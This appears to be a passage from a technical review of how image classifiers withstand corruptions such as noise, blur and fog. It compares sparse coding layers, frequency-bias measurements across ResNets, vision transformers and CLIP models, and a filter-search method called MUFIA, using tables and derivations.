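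Luther and Seung's finding does not necessarily conflict with Paiton and colleagues' result, because they measured the code itself, while Paiton and colleagues measured the output of a trained classifier, which can learn to ignore unstable parts of the code. Luther and Seung also found that a simple linear classifier did better on sparse codes than on pixels when it had many labelled examples, and worse when it had few. MNIST is an easy and unusual dataset, though, so the ratios might be smaller or larger for photographs.

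A network can avoid the amplification by passing on the reconstruction $Dz$ instead of the code. If a small disturbance doesn't switch any atom on or off, the reconstruction changes only by the part of the disturbance that the active atoms can represent, which is never larger than the disturbance itself. Teti notes in the slides for a talk, *LCANets*, that earlier sparse coding defences reconstructed the image before classifying it. LCANets and Dai and colleagues' networks pass on the code, so elastic distortion might be a particular weakness for them.

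### Frequency-by-frequency measurements

Apparently no one has published a measurement of how much a sparse coding layer suppresses each spatial frequency. The claim that such a layer acts like a low-pass filter is based on results with noise and on the fact that fine detail in photographs is weak.

Two other studies use "sparse" to mean that most of a network's connections are zero, not that the network computes a sparse code. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) presents Fourier heat maps for such networks on CIFAR-10. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) weakens high or low frequencies in test images and finds that sparsely connected networks lose less accuracy than dense ones when the high frequencies are weakened.

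The closest analysis, *Neural Image Compression* (2023), studies learned image compressors. It uses a simplified model in which a compressor trained on natural images keeps frequencies below a cut-off and discards the rest. The compressor therefore leaves corruption below the cut-off unchanged and removes corruption above it along with the image's own detail. The model predicts less robustness to strong low-frequency corruptions, as with the haze in the worked example, but it doesn't capture how a strong edge survives a threshold in sparse coding.

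A direct test would add a single wave to many photographs, as in a Fourier heat map, and measure how much of the wave remains in the reconstruction and how much the code changes. It would need to use several amplitudes, because a threshold can remove a faint wave but let through most of a strong one at the same frequency.

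## How networks with sparse coding layers perform on corrupted images

In LCANets, Teti and colleagues used the locally competitive algorithm as the first layer of a ResNet. The layer learns its atoms from images without labels, and the rest of the network then learns to classify the codes. The design imitates the brain's V1 area, where few neurons are active at a time and neighbours compete. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (Dapello et al., 2020) had earlier introduced VOneNet, which also puts a model of V1 in front of an ordinary network, but that model leaves out sparsity and competition.

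In the slides for a talk, Teti compares LCANets on CIFAR-10-C with ordinary ResNets, VOneNets and an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and claims state-of-the-art robustness to corruptions and noise. The paper's abstract reports accuracy close to that of standard networks on clean images and significantly greater accuracy "under various image corruptions". Neither the abstract nor the slides give accuracies for individual corruptions or mention spatial frequency, so they don't show whether the front end helps in fog or snow, or whether it works by shifting the network towards low frequencies.

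The front end alone did not withstand attacks made with full knowledge of it, but it made adversarially trained networks more robust to both attacks and corruptions. Separate results for fog would be especially useful, because adversarial training alone more than doubled the drop in accuracy that fog caused in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The group's next paper, *LCANets++* (2023), by Dibbo, Moore, Kenyon and Teti, applies the approach to sound instead of images.

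### SDNet on four kinds of noise

Dai and colleagues give more detailed results for their SDNet-18, a ResNet-18 with a sparse coding layer in place of the first convolution. It trains almost as fast as ResNet-18 and is about as accurate on clean images, with 95.2% against ResNet-18's 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 69.5% against 69.0% on ImageNet. They trained it on clean images with a sparsity penalty $\lambda$ of 0.1, then tested it on noisy images, first with the same $\lambda$ and then with a larger value chosen to suit the noise.

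| Gaussian noise severity (CIFAR-10-C) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (%) | 79.4 | 56.2 | 34.9 | 28.2 | 23.5 | 44.4 |
| SDNet-18, $\lambda=0.1$ (%) | 81.8 | 63.5 | 43.9 | 35.8 | 27.9 | 50.6 |
| SDNet-18, $\lambda$ adjusted (%) | 84.8 | 74.9 | 61.4 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 64.9 |

With $\lambda$ unchanged, the average gain is 6 points, only a little more than the difference between two ordinary ResNet-18s (the one in the gradient-penalty experiments scored 48.7% on the same test). SCN, an older network that also uses sparse coding, provides better evidence for the method. Dai and colleagues found that SCN's accuracy on all four kinds of noise was within 0.4 points of SDNet's, even though SCN has a different design and about a sixteenth as many parameters.

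Adjusting $\lambda$ matters more. It raises accuracy by 3 points at severity 1 and by 21 at severity 5, where the network still misclassifies half of the images.

| Accuracy (%), average of five severities | ResNet-18 | SDNet-18, $\lambda=0.1$ | SDNet-18, $\lambda$ adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10-C**, Gaussian noise | 44.4 | 50.6 | 64.9 |
| Shot noise | 57.9 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| Speckle noise | 62.2 | 67.1 | 71.4 |
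| Impulse noise | 51.7 | 54.1 | 57.5 |
| **ImageNet-C**, Gaussian noise | 22.7 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| Shot noise | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.6 |
| Impulse noise | 17.4 | 19.1 | 22.0 |

The gain is smallest on impulse noise, as the theory predicts, but running the solver longer helps most there. With eight iterations per image instead of two, accuracy rises by 3.7 points on ImageNet-C's impulse noise, 1.8 on its Gaussian noise and 0.3 on clean images. This may be because atoms don't compete until the second iteration, so a two-iteration solver has only one round to correct a wrong choice.

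Sparse coding may not handle noise better than a simple filter does. On CIFAR-10 with shot noise, accuracy drops 37.7 points from its clean level for ResNet-18 and 24.1 points for the adjusted SDNet, a 36% smaller drop. Yin and colleagues' low-pass front end made the drop 37% smaller, though on a different network. But the filter lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, while SDNet loses almost none because $\lambda$ can be set back to 0.1 for clean images.

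### Choosing lambda for a noisy test set

In practice, nobody knows in advance how noisy the images will be. Dai and colleagues estimate it from the residual $x-Dz$, the part of the input that the layer fails to reconstruct, which grows as noise increases. Their calibration has four steps:

1. Add noise of one type to the training images at several levels.
2. At each level, run the trained network with $\lambda=0.1$ and record the average size of the residual.
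3. Try a range of values of $\lambda$ on the same noisy images and keep the most accurate one.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts the best $\lambda$ from the residual.

At test time, the network processes the whole test set at $\lambda=0.1$ to measure the average residual, then processes it again with the $\lambda$ that the line gives for that residual. Even for the mildest Gaussian noise, this $\lambda$ is about five times the one used in training.

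The fitted line differs between Gaussian, shot, speckle and impulse noise, so the user must know the type of noise, though not its amount. The procedure also sets a single $\lambda$ for the whole test set. This suits a benchmark in which every image has the same corruption at the same severity, but not a mixed stream of clean, noisy and foggy images.

The calibration also needs labelled images with the right type of noise, and someone who has those could train on them instead. Yin and colleagues' network with noise augmentation scored 92.3% on CIFAR-10 shot noise, compared with 71.1% for SDNet. SDNet is more useful as evidence about sparse coding, because Dai and colleagues used noisy images to fit only the rule for choosing $\lambda$.

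### Learning lambda and adapting it without labels

A newer method can be used without knowing the type of noise. In *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) learn $\lambda$ together with the network's weights. They differentiate through the solver's steps to calculate how the training loss changes with $\lambda$, and add a small penalty on the size of the codes to favour sparse ones. Each sparse coding layer has its own $\lambda$, and the learned values are generally smaller in early layers than in late ones.

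To adapt the network to corrupted images, they freeze the weights and adjust only $\lambda$, using 100 of the corrupted images without labels. Apart from a small constant, each layer contributes the following to the loss:

$$\log R(\lambda)-\log\frac{q}{1+q},\qquad q=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_0}$$

$R$ is the squared reconstruction error on the corrupted images divided by a reference error, and $\lambda_0$ is the value of $\lambda$ learned in training. A larger $\lambda$ raises the first term by making the reconstruction worse, but lowers the second.

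A simple case shows why the best $\lambda$ rises with noise. If the atoms are orthonormal, a coefficient below the threshold leaves all its energy in the residual, while one above the threshold leaves $\lambda^2$. With $k$ active atoms and a total energy $N$ in the coefficients below the threshold, the squared error is $N+k\lambda^2$. Treating $N$ and $k$ as fixed and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

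$$k\lambda_0^2\,q^2(1+2q)=N.$$

Noise increases $N$, so $q$ has to rise. It rises slowly, because going from $q=1$ to $q=2$ takes almost seven times as much energy below the threshold. The direction agrees with Qin and colleagues, who report that the adapted $\lambda$ increases with severity for all four kinds of noise.

On CIFAR-10-C Gaussian noise, the network scores 66.8% with one sparse coding layer and 68.3% when sparse coding replaces every convolution. Both versions score higher than SDNet (64.9%), but they are also more accurate than SDNet on clean images.

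| Network | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Points lost | ImageNet, clean (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.5 | 44.4 | 51 | 69.0 | 22.7 | 46 |
| SDNet-18, $\lambda$ adjusted | 95.2 | 64.9 | 30 | 69.5 | 29.2 | 40 |
| Learned $\lambda$, first layer, adapted | 96.2 | 66.8 | 29 | 71.1 | 30.0 | 41 |
| Learned $\lambda$, all layers, adapted | 97.7 | 68.3 | 29 | 72.5 | 31.0 | 42 |

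The 2026 networks' accuracy drops about as much from clean to noisy images as SDNet's does, and slightly more on ImageNet. The main advance in robustness is that the method doesn't need labels or knowledge of the noise type. Replacing every convolution slows training on ImageNet to 153 images per second, compared with 2,100 for ResNet-18.

Qin and colleagues also compare adapting $\lambda$ with a common alternative, updating normalisation statistics. Many networks rescale each internal feature using a mean and a spread stored during training. Corruption changes both, so recomputing them on corrupted images often helps. Qin and colleagues report that this raises SDNet's accuracy on Gaussian noise to 64.9%, while adapting $\lambda$ raises it to 65.3%, and they conclude that adapting $\lambda$ is more effective.

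That conclusion is doubtful because the difference is small and the scores listed for updated statistics may be mislabelled. Those scores are 64.91%, 71.11%, 71.39% and 57.45% on the four CIFAR-10-C noises, and Dai and colleagues' scores for SDNet with adjusted $\lambda$ were 64.92%, 71.13%, 71.42% and 57.48%. The three ImageNet-C scores match just as closely. Two different methods would be very unlikely to agree within 0.04 points on all seven tests, so the row may show Dai and colleagues' $\lambda$ adjustment instead. If it does, the paper contains no comparison with updated statistics.

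The method also allows the normalisation statistics to be updated while $\lambda$ is adapted, so some of its gain may come from the updated statistics. The two effects are hard to separate because raising $\lambda$ shrinks the layer's outputs, which changes the statistics of every later layer. A fair test would adapt $\lambda$ alone, the statistics alone, and then both.

### Cleaning the picture before classification

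Sparse coding can also clean up an image for an existing classifier. In WARP-LCA, Kasenbacher and colleagues reconstruct the image from its code and pass the reconstruction to one of three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Ordinary LCA starts with all its neurons at zero and needs hundreds of steps, so the researchers trained a separate network to predict a good starting state.

They tested the two versions on Gaussian noise only, with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.2 even though they note that different noise levels normally need different values. For every classifier and noise level, WARP-LCA with 200 steps gave higher accuracy than ordinary LCA with 800. Solving the sparse coding problem better therefore seems to help classification. But because they compared two ways of solving the same problem, the result is weak evidence of how sparse coding compares with other defences against noise.

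Their reconstruction results suggest a limit on how much noise this approach can remove. At a $\lambda$ of 0.15, WARP-LCA uses an average of 1,232 active coefficients for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, and loses less than 1% of the image's variance. If the same atoms stayed active under noise, the reconstruction could keep up to 40% of the noise energy, compared with 22% for Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter. A larger $\lambda$ would remove more noise, but also more of the image.

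Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Network Learning via Inverse Scale Variational Sparsification*, apply sparsity to the differences between neighbouring pixels, without a dictionary of atoms. Their method starts from a blank image and restores the most significant differences first, stopping before the fine grain returns. They argue that filtering by frequency blurs edges and texture, while their method removes faint variation and keeps high-contrast detail. They report promising results on noisy, adversarial and low-resolution images. Of these, low resolution is the closest to blur, since both remove fine detail.

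### The gap beyond noise

SDNet and the 2026 method have results only for noise. The first version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), already listed nineteen corruptions, fifteen of which are not noise. Dai and colleagues say they tested only noise because their pixel-by-pixel objective suits it better. That is a good reason to expect the largest gains on noise, but it doesn't establish whether the layer reduces accuracy on foggy images.

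The results for LCANets also don't show whether sparse coding helps with corruptions other than noise, because gains on noise alone can raise an average. If a network gained as much as the adjusted SDNet on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise and nothing on the other twelve main corruptions, its average would rise by 2.6 points.

In the absence of separate results for blur, fog and snow, the theory can at least provide predictions to test. The clearest is for faded images. Suppose an image and $\lambda$ are both multiplied by a factor $a$. Writing the new code as $z=aw$ gives

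$$\tfrac12\lVert ax-Dz\rVert_2^2+a\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1=a^2\left(\tfrac12\lVert x-Dw\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1\right),$$

so the best code is the original one multiplied by $a$. Halving an image's contrast while leaving $\lambda$ at 0.1 therefore has the same effect as keeping full contrast and doubling $\lambda$ to 0.2, except that the code is half as strong. The next table applies this to a layer trained with $\lambda=0.1$. It ignores the image's average colour and any competition between the haze and the photograph.

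| Corruption at severity 5 | Strength of the photograph that remains | $\lambda$ with the same effect at full contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, CIFAR-10-C | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fog, ImageNet-C | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Contrast, CIFAR-10-C | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Contrast, ImageNet-C | 0.05 | 2.0 |

On these figures, the fading in fog should do only moderate damage, because its equivalent $\lambda$ is lower than the 0.49 that Dai and colleagues' method chose for the mildest Gaussian noise. The strongest contrast reduction in ImageNet-C should do much more damage.

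Ideally, $\lambda$ would be lower for faded images and higher for noisy ones. Raising it to 0.94 for strong noise and leaving it there would make the network much worse on fog, because a $\lambda$ of 0.94 on the strongest CIFAR-10-C fog would have the same effect as a $\lambda$ of 2.35 on a clear picture. This trade-off between noise and fog would come from how faint the detail is rather than from its frequency.

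Both methods of choosing $\lambda$ should correctly lower it on faded images, at least in the orthonormal case. Fading makes the residual smaller, so Dai and colleagues' line would give a smaller $\lambda$ if it still held in that range. Fading also reduces $N$, so Qin and colleagues' loss would give a smaller $\lambda$ too. Neither method would respond to the haze itself, because a strong coefficient leaves $\lambda^2$ in the residual regardless of the coefficient's size. Blur should also lower $\lambda$, because it removes faint detail.

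The two methods might change $\lambda$ in opposite directions on snow. Bright streaks activate extra atoms, which increases $k$. The residual then grows, and Dai and colleagues' line gives a larger $\lambda$, while the formula derived from Qin and colleagues' loss gives a smaller one. A smaller $\lambda$ would preserve more of the object behind the snow.

SDNet also hasn't been tested on elastic distortion, which Luther and Seung's results suggest may be a weak point. Luther and Seung also found that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training example, did worse on sparse codes than on the original pixels. SDNet's later layers could learn to compensate for unstable codes, but Dai and colleagues trained them only on clean images. Since SDNet's code is public, testing a trained network on the other fifteen corruptions would be fairly easy.

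## Whether frequency bias predicts robustness across models and image types

Most of the experiments so far compare two networks that differ only in their filter, penalty or training images. If frequency bias is a main cause of robustness, it should also predict which of many separately trained networks is most robust to corrupted images.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this on 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained on ImageNet. The methods include ordinary training, adversarial training, many kinds of augmentation, newer training recipes, and contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same unlabelled picture.

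To measure low-frequency bias, Gavrikov and Keuper kept only the lowest 10, 20, 30 or 40% of frequencies in the test images (up to 11 cycles at 10% and 44 at 40%). They averaged a network's accuracy over the four filters and divided it by its accuracy on unfiltered images. A high score means the network relies little on fine detail. Their high-frequency bias is the same ratio for high-pass filters.

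| Training method | Low-frequency bias | High-frequency bias | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.01 | 76.2 | 41.1 |
| DINO (contrastive) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 75.3 | 39.6 |
| Adversarial, strongest setting | 0.78 | 0.00 | 54.5 | 28.8 |
| Noise augmentation | 0.79 | 0.01 | 67.2 | 44.4 |
| AugMix | 0.74 | 0.02 | 77.5 | 50.8 |
| DeepAugment | 0.77 | 0.06 | 76.7 | 54.4 |
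| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.84 | 0.09 | 75.8 | 59.5 |
| PRIME (random spatial, spectral and colour changes) | 0.71 | 0.13 | 76.9 | 55.3 |

Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with corruption robustness, though it was correlated with robustness to adversarial attack. The table shows why, since strong adversarial training, noise augmentation and DeepAugment give nearly the same low-frequency bias but ImageNet-C accuracy ranging from 28.8% to 54.4%. Differences in clean accuracy explain only part of this range. The three networks keep 53%, 66% and 71% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images, and the ordinary network, with a much lower bias, keeps 54%.

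High-frequency bias was a better predictor, with a moderate to strong positive correlation with accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and stylised images, and a negative one with adversarial robustness. But nearly all the networks scored 0.02 or less on this measure, so their ranking depends largely on tiny differences. Even the network with the highest score recognised only about 9% of the high-pass images, and beyond a certain point a higher score did not improve robustness further.

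Training can improve a network's use of both low and high frequencies at once, so a high score on one measure does not imply a low score on the other. The network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix has the highest low-frequency bias of all 48 and the second-highest high-frequency bias. It still depends mostly on low frequencies, since it recognises only about 7% of the high-pass images, but the ordinary network recognises only about 1%.

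Gavrikov and Keuper also measured shape bias, using pictures that combine one object's outline with another's texture, such as the outline of a bear filled with clocks. Shape bias is the share of correct answers that follow the shape. People score 0.96 and the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.21. Networks with more shape bias were consistently less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated only with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and similar depictions.

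Shape bias and low-frequency bias are related (a rank correlation of 0.66) but not interchangeable. A network trained only on pictures with altered textures had a shape bias of 0.81, but its low-frequency bias was 0.56, lower than the ordinary network's.

Another measure was the critical band, the range of frequencies in which added noise most disrupts recognition. Networks with a narrower band tended to be more accurate on clean and corrupted images. The band's centre frequency did not correlate with performance on any benchmark. Most of the correlations disappeared when Gavrikov and Keuper used an earlier version of the test with fewer images and broader classes, so these results depend on the details of the test.

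### Why an effect can vanish in a comparison

These results seem to conflict with the filtering experiments, in which changing a network's frequency bias clearly changed its errors. One reason is that Gavrikov and Keuper used only average accuracy on ImageNet-C. Yin and colleagues' low-pass front end changed accuracy by between −17 and +18 points on five ImageNet corruptions (Gaussian noise, defocus blur, glass blur, fog and contrast), but raised the average over the five by less than one point. If a change in frequency bias raises accuracy on noise and lowers it on fog, frequency bias could predict accuracy on each corruption perfectly and still have almost no correlation with the average.

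Another reason is that training methods change many things at once. Let $B$ be a network's low-frequency bias and suppose its accuracy is $R=\beta B+U$, where $\beta$ is the true effect of the bias and $U$ covers everything else. Across a set of networks,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(B,R)=\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(B)+\mathrm{Cov}(B,U).$$

The two terms can cancel. For example, suppose raising $B$ by 0.2 adds 10 points to accuracy, and an ordinary network has 40% accuracy. One training method raises $B$ by 0.2 and changes nothing else, so accuracy rises to 50%. Another raises $B$ by the same amount but also lowers accuracy by 20 points for unrelated reasons, so accuracy falls to 30%. The two high-bias networks average 40%, the same as the ordinary one, so the correlation between $B$ and accuracy is zero even though the bias helped both.

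Something like this probably happened here, because strong adversarial training raises low-frequency bias and also sharply lowers clean accuracy. When Gavrikov and Keuper left out the adversarially trained networks, low-frequency bias correlated moderately with corruption robustness. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with more low-frequency bias tended to be less robust to corruptions. A relationship that rises and then falls can also produce a rank correlation near zero, and Li and colleagues found that moderate blurring helped but heavy blurring hurt.

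The moderate correlation is not strong evidence of a causal effect either. A low-pass filter closely resembles blur, and five of the nineteen corruptions in this version of ImageNet-C are blurs, so the bias measure and the robustness measure partly test the same ability. Strong augmentation could also improve both without one causing the other.

So the lack of correlation is consistent with the filtering experiments. It shows that frequency bias has a small effect on average robustness compared with the other effects of training, and that the bias is a poor way to choose between networks.

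### Tissue, textiles and terrain

All 48 networks learned to recognise ImageNet's classes, which are mostly objects with distinctive outlines. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* examines images that mostly lack such outlines, including microscope slides of bowel tissue, fabrics, and ground surfaces such as leaves and grass. It also covers the task of telling real photographs from AI-generated ones.

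The researchers trained ResNet-50s from scratch and split each test image into cosine waves, grouped from coarse to fine. They deleted one group at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. On all the texture tasks, a few of the lowest frequencies accounted for most of the network's accuracy. The lowest group alone contributed 28% on terrain and 24% on tissue. That group is the image's average colour, so these networks depended heavily on overall colour and brightness.

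They then deleted low frequencies from the training and test images. Accuracy on clean images rose by up to 10%, and for tissue it rose from 84% to 88%. The finer detail was better evidence, but the networks had not learned to use it well when coarse information was also available.

This helps explain the fog results mentioned earlier, a loss of up to 70% and a recovery of up to 40%. The networks may have recovered because they had learned to use finer detail, but also because the researchers deleted the low frequencies from the test images after adding fog, which removed much of the haze. Yin and colleagues' high-pass front end also improved accuracy on ImageNet fog, without any evidence of a shortcut. Training a network on the reduced images and testing it on fog with the haze left in would help separate the two causes, although the test images would contain frequencies the network had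 never seen.

Mild Gaussian blur barely affected the networks trained on full images, as one would expect if they used little fine detail. However, the blur was milder than the fog it is compared with. At ImageNet-C severity 1, a wave of 10 cycles keeps 96% of its strength after blurring, while fog gives the haze a weight of 0.60 in an image with a pure white pixel. After training without low frequencies, the networks did better on some blurred images and worse on others, because they used detail that blur removes.

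The CIFAR-10 network drew on a wider range of frequencies, and deleting the lowest ones improved clean accuracy by only 0.6%, not much more than the variation between training runs. Its accuracy in fog stayed close to its clean accuracy, but the fog was also much weaker if the researchers used the CIFAR-10-C settings, which have a haze weight of 0.17 at severity 1.

The study places most of CIFAR-10's useful information in the lower half of the spectrum. This seems to contradict the earlier evidence that CIFAR-10 networks rely on fine detail, mostly because the study defines low frequency differently. It adds the horizontal and vertical frequencies together, so its lower half includes a wave with 15 cycles across the image and none down it. Most other studies would classify that wave as high-frequency.

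The rule that clean-trained networks depend on high frequencies therefore describes CIFAR-10 better than it describes classifiers in general, and the house-number networks were already an exception. Wang and colleagues' results on artificial images fit a more general rule, that a network depends on whichever frequencies make its classes easiest to learn. If so, a clean-trained network can depend on low frequencies, and fail in fog, without any noise augmentation. The frequency explanation also predicts that the texture networks should withstand pixel noise quite well, but the study tested only fog, Gaussian blur and elastic distortion.

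Photographs of objects can have low-frequency shortcuts too. On NICO++, a set of photographs grouped by background, the researchers trained networks on four backgrounds and tested them on a new one. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by 8% in one test and 4% in another. Results for satellite and galaxy images fell in between. Accuracy dropped by about 1% on clean images and rose by 3 to 7% on average over the three corruptions.

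Removing low frequencies affected three large pretrained models differently. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's frozen features for the terrain images. Without low frequencies, DINOv2 improved by up to 1.5% on clean images and 4% on corrupted ones, while DINOv3, with about ten times as many parameters, did not benefit. CLIP relied most on low frequencies, and its accuracy fell sharply without them. The three models differ in size, data and training method, so the comparison does not show that scale removes shortcuts. Because they were frozen, they also couldn't learn new features from the filtered images, unlike the ResNet-50s.

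### Attention and convolution

A network's design could also set its frequency bias. Vision transformers use self-attention, which gives each image patch a weighted average of information from all the patches. Averaging smooths out differences, so self-attention should act as a low-pass filter. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) derives this mathematically and argues that the other parts of a transformer slow the loss of high frequencies but don't reverse it.

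In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022), Park and Kim found that, on ImageNet, self-attention layers almost always reduced the high-frequency part of a transformer's internal features, while the layers between them, which they compare to convolutions, increased it. They also found that a vision transformer was vulnerable to low-frequency noise and a ResNet to high-frequency noise. This suggests that transformers should do better than ResNets on noisy images and worse in fog.

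But "high-frequency" means something different inside the network. A common transformer divides a 224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches, and the finest pattern this grid can hold has 7 cycles across the image. Attention smooths variation between patches, but pixel grain lies mostly within a patch, where the network encodes it in the list of numbers that describes the patch. Smoothing between patches could still average out some errors caused by noise, but it is not the same as removing fine detail from the picture.

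Filtering tests broadly support the difference between convolutional networks and transformers. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) finds that convolutional networks depend more on high-frequency texture than transformers do. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), a standard transformer did better than a ResNet on the low-frequency parts of images but worse on the high-frequency parts. Three transformers with convolution-like steps or features at several scales roughly matched the standard transformer on low frequencies and beat it on high ones, so the pattern depends on the details of the architecture.

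Krishnamachari and colleagues' gradient measurements fit less well, since their vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies while one convolutional network was more sensitive to low ones. Gradients measure sensitivity rather than reliance, so both results may be right. If they are, the frequencies a transformer relies on are a weak basis for predicting how it handles noise.

### CLIP models on separate corruptions

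Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, provide a more direct test because they report results for each corruption separately. They measure simplicity bias, a network's tendency to fit its data with simple functions, by comparing sensitivity to low and high frequencies in CLIP models they had trained further on CIFAR-10.

For two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ from different classes, they gradually replace one frequency band of the first image with the same band of the second. The sensitivity to band $k$ is the total change in the network's score $z$ along the way, divided by the distance between the two bands:

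$$S^k=\mathbb{E}\sum_q\frac{\lvert z_{q+1}-z_q\rvert}{\lVert x_1^k-x_2^k\rVert_2}$$

The bias is the low-band sensitivity divided by the high-band sensitivity. To increase it, Chang and colleagues rounded off the sharp corner in the ResNets' standard activation function and scaled down the outputs of the normalisation layers in the transformer, ViT-B/16. The table gives accuracy at severity 3.

| CLIP model | Low/high sensitivity | Shot noise (%) | Impulse noise (%) | Defocus blur (%) | Snow (%) | Fog (%) | Contrast (%) |
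|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 1.59 | 38.6 | 55.9 | 92.3 | 88.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-50, moderate smoothing | 2.24 | 38.8 | 63.3 | 93.7 | 89.3 | 94.4 | 91.7 |
| ResNet-50, strong smoothing | 2.39 | 26.2 | 55.4 | 93.9 | 88.6 | 94.4 | 91.4 |
| ResNet-101, original | 0.57 | 55.5 | 65.3 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 94.6 | 91.7 |
| ResNet-101, strong smoothing | 0.85 | 47.4 | 68.2 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 94.3 | 92.5 |
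| ViT-B/16, original | 3.18 | 72.4 | 87.4 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 96.7 | 96.1 |
| ViT-B/16, scaled down | 3.31 | 63.1 | 89.1 | 96.8 | 94.6 | 96.6 | 95.9 |

The strongest push towards low frequencies lowered accuracy on shot noise by 8 to 12 points in all three models and changed accuracy on fog by less than a point. Usually, such a push raises accuracy on noise and lowers it on fog. Accuracy on the contrast corruption improved in both ResNets. Chang and colleagues suggest that too much simplicity bias is less useful here because the corruptions cover a broad range of frequencies, but that does not explain why the largest loss is on high-frequency noise.

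The comparison between models gives the frequency explanation no more support. ResNet-101 has a much lower ratio than ResNet-50 but is 17 points more accurate on shot noise. The transformer has the highest ratio and the best accuracy on noise, as the frequency explanation predicts, but it also has the best accuracy in fog. Fog lowers its accuracy by only 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 points for ResNet-50. These results show no sign that a transformer's preference for low frequencies makes it worse in fog, although fog at this severity is too mild to reveal much.

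The choice of bands may be a problem. CLIP models enlarge CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images to 224 pixels, which moves the finest original detail to about 14% of the new maximum frequency. If Chang and colleagues applied their bands after enlargement, nearly all of the image and of the noise in CIFAR-10-C would fall in their low band (0 to 25%). The ratio would then be a poor indicator of how a network responds to that noise.

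### Searching for the worst filter

Standard corruptions test only a few of the ways an image's spectrum can change. Machiraju, Herzog and Frossard (2023), in *Frequency-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Deep Learning Models against Image Corruptions*, instead search for a damaging change to each image. Their method, MUFIA, multiplies each cosine wave in the image's brightness by an adjustable number and leaves its colour information unchanged. Over 100 steps, it adjusts these multipliers to make the network misclassify the image while keeping the spectrum similar to the original. MUFIA uses 1,024 multipliers for a CIFAR image and 3,136 for an ImageNet image, where it applies the same set to every 56-by-56-pixel block.

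| Network | Clean (%) | Common corruptions (%) | After MUFIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10**, ordinary training | 95.3 | 73.5 | 0 |
| AugMix | 95.8 | 89.1 | 0 |
| PRIME | 93.1 | 89.1 | 2.3 |
| CARD | 96.6 | 92.8 | 38.7 |
| **ImageNet**, ordinary training | 76.7 | 39.5 | 0.7 |
| AugMix | 77.3 | 49.3 | 0.4 |
| PRIME | 75.3 | 56.4 | 0.5 |
| DeiT-B, a vision transformer | 81.4 | 67.6 | 6.7 |

The altered images usually look slightly blurred, darker or brighter. Networks that do well on the standard corruptions still fail on almost all of these images. The exception is CARD, a group of networks from which researchers had removed 95% of the connections. One hypothesis is that CARD does better because removing connections reduces overfitting, which has no obvious link to frequency.

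These scores are not comparable with accuracy on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C, because MUFIA uses full knowledge of the network to design a separate filter for each image, while ordinary blur is not designed around the network. The low scores show that damaging filters exist for most images, but not that weather or a poor camera would often produce them. Because MUFIA only multiplies waves already in the picture, it can imitate blur or lost contrast much better than haze or random noise.

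Machiraju and colleagues also use the filters to infer each network's frequency bias. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the filters changed high frequencies much more than low ones for every network except CARD, while on ImageNet they changed low frequencies for all the networks. The difference between datasets is informative because the same search produced both results. The general preference for altering high frequencies is less informative, because MUFIA measures similarity by the angle between the original and altered spectra. Low frequencies hold most of a photograph's energy, so changing the faint high frequencies barely reduces the measured similarity. Darkening the whole image barely reduces it either, because multiplying every wave by the same number leaves the angle unchanged. The search therefore favours certain changes regardless of the network's bias.

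### Explanations that do not start from frequency

Differences in robustness may partly reflect how good a network is overall rather than its frequency bias, but overall quality can't fully explain them. Gavrikov and Keuper found that ImageNet accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the other benchmarks, excluding adversarial attacks and stylised images. CLIP's transformer also leads on both clean and corrupted images. However, the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix is 18 points more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, despite being slightly less accurate on clean images.

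Yang and colleagues, who cite Gavrikov and Keuper's results against explanations based on bias, propose the stability of a network's internal features. For a detector whose output changes from $z$ to $\hat z$ when corruption $h$ changes the image $x$, they calculate

$$D=\frac{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert}.$$

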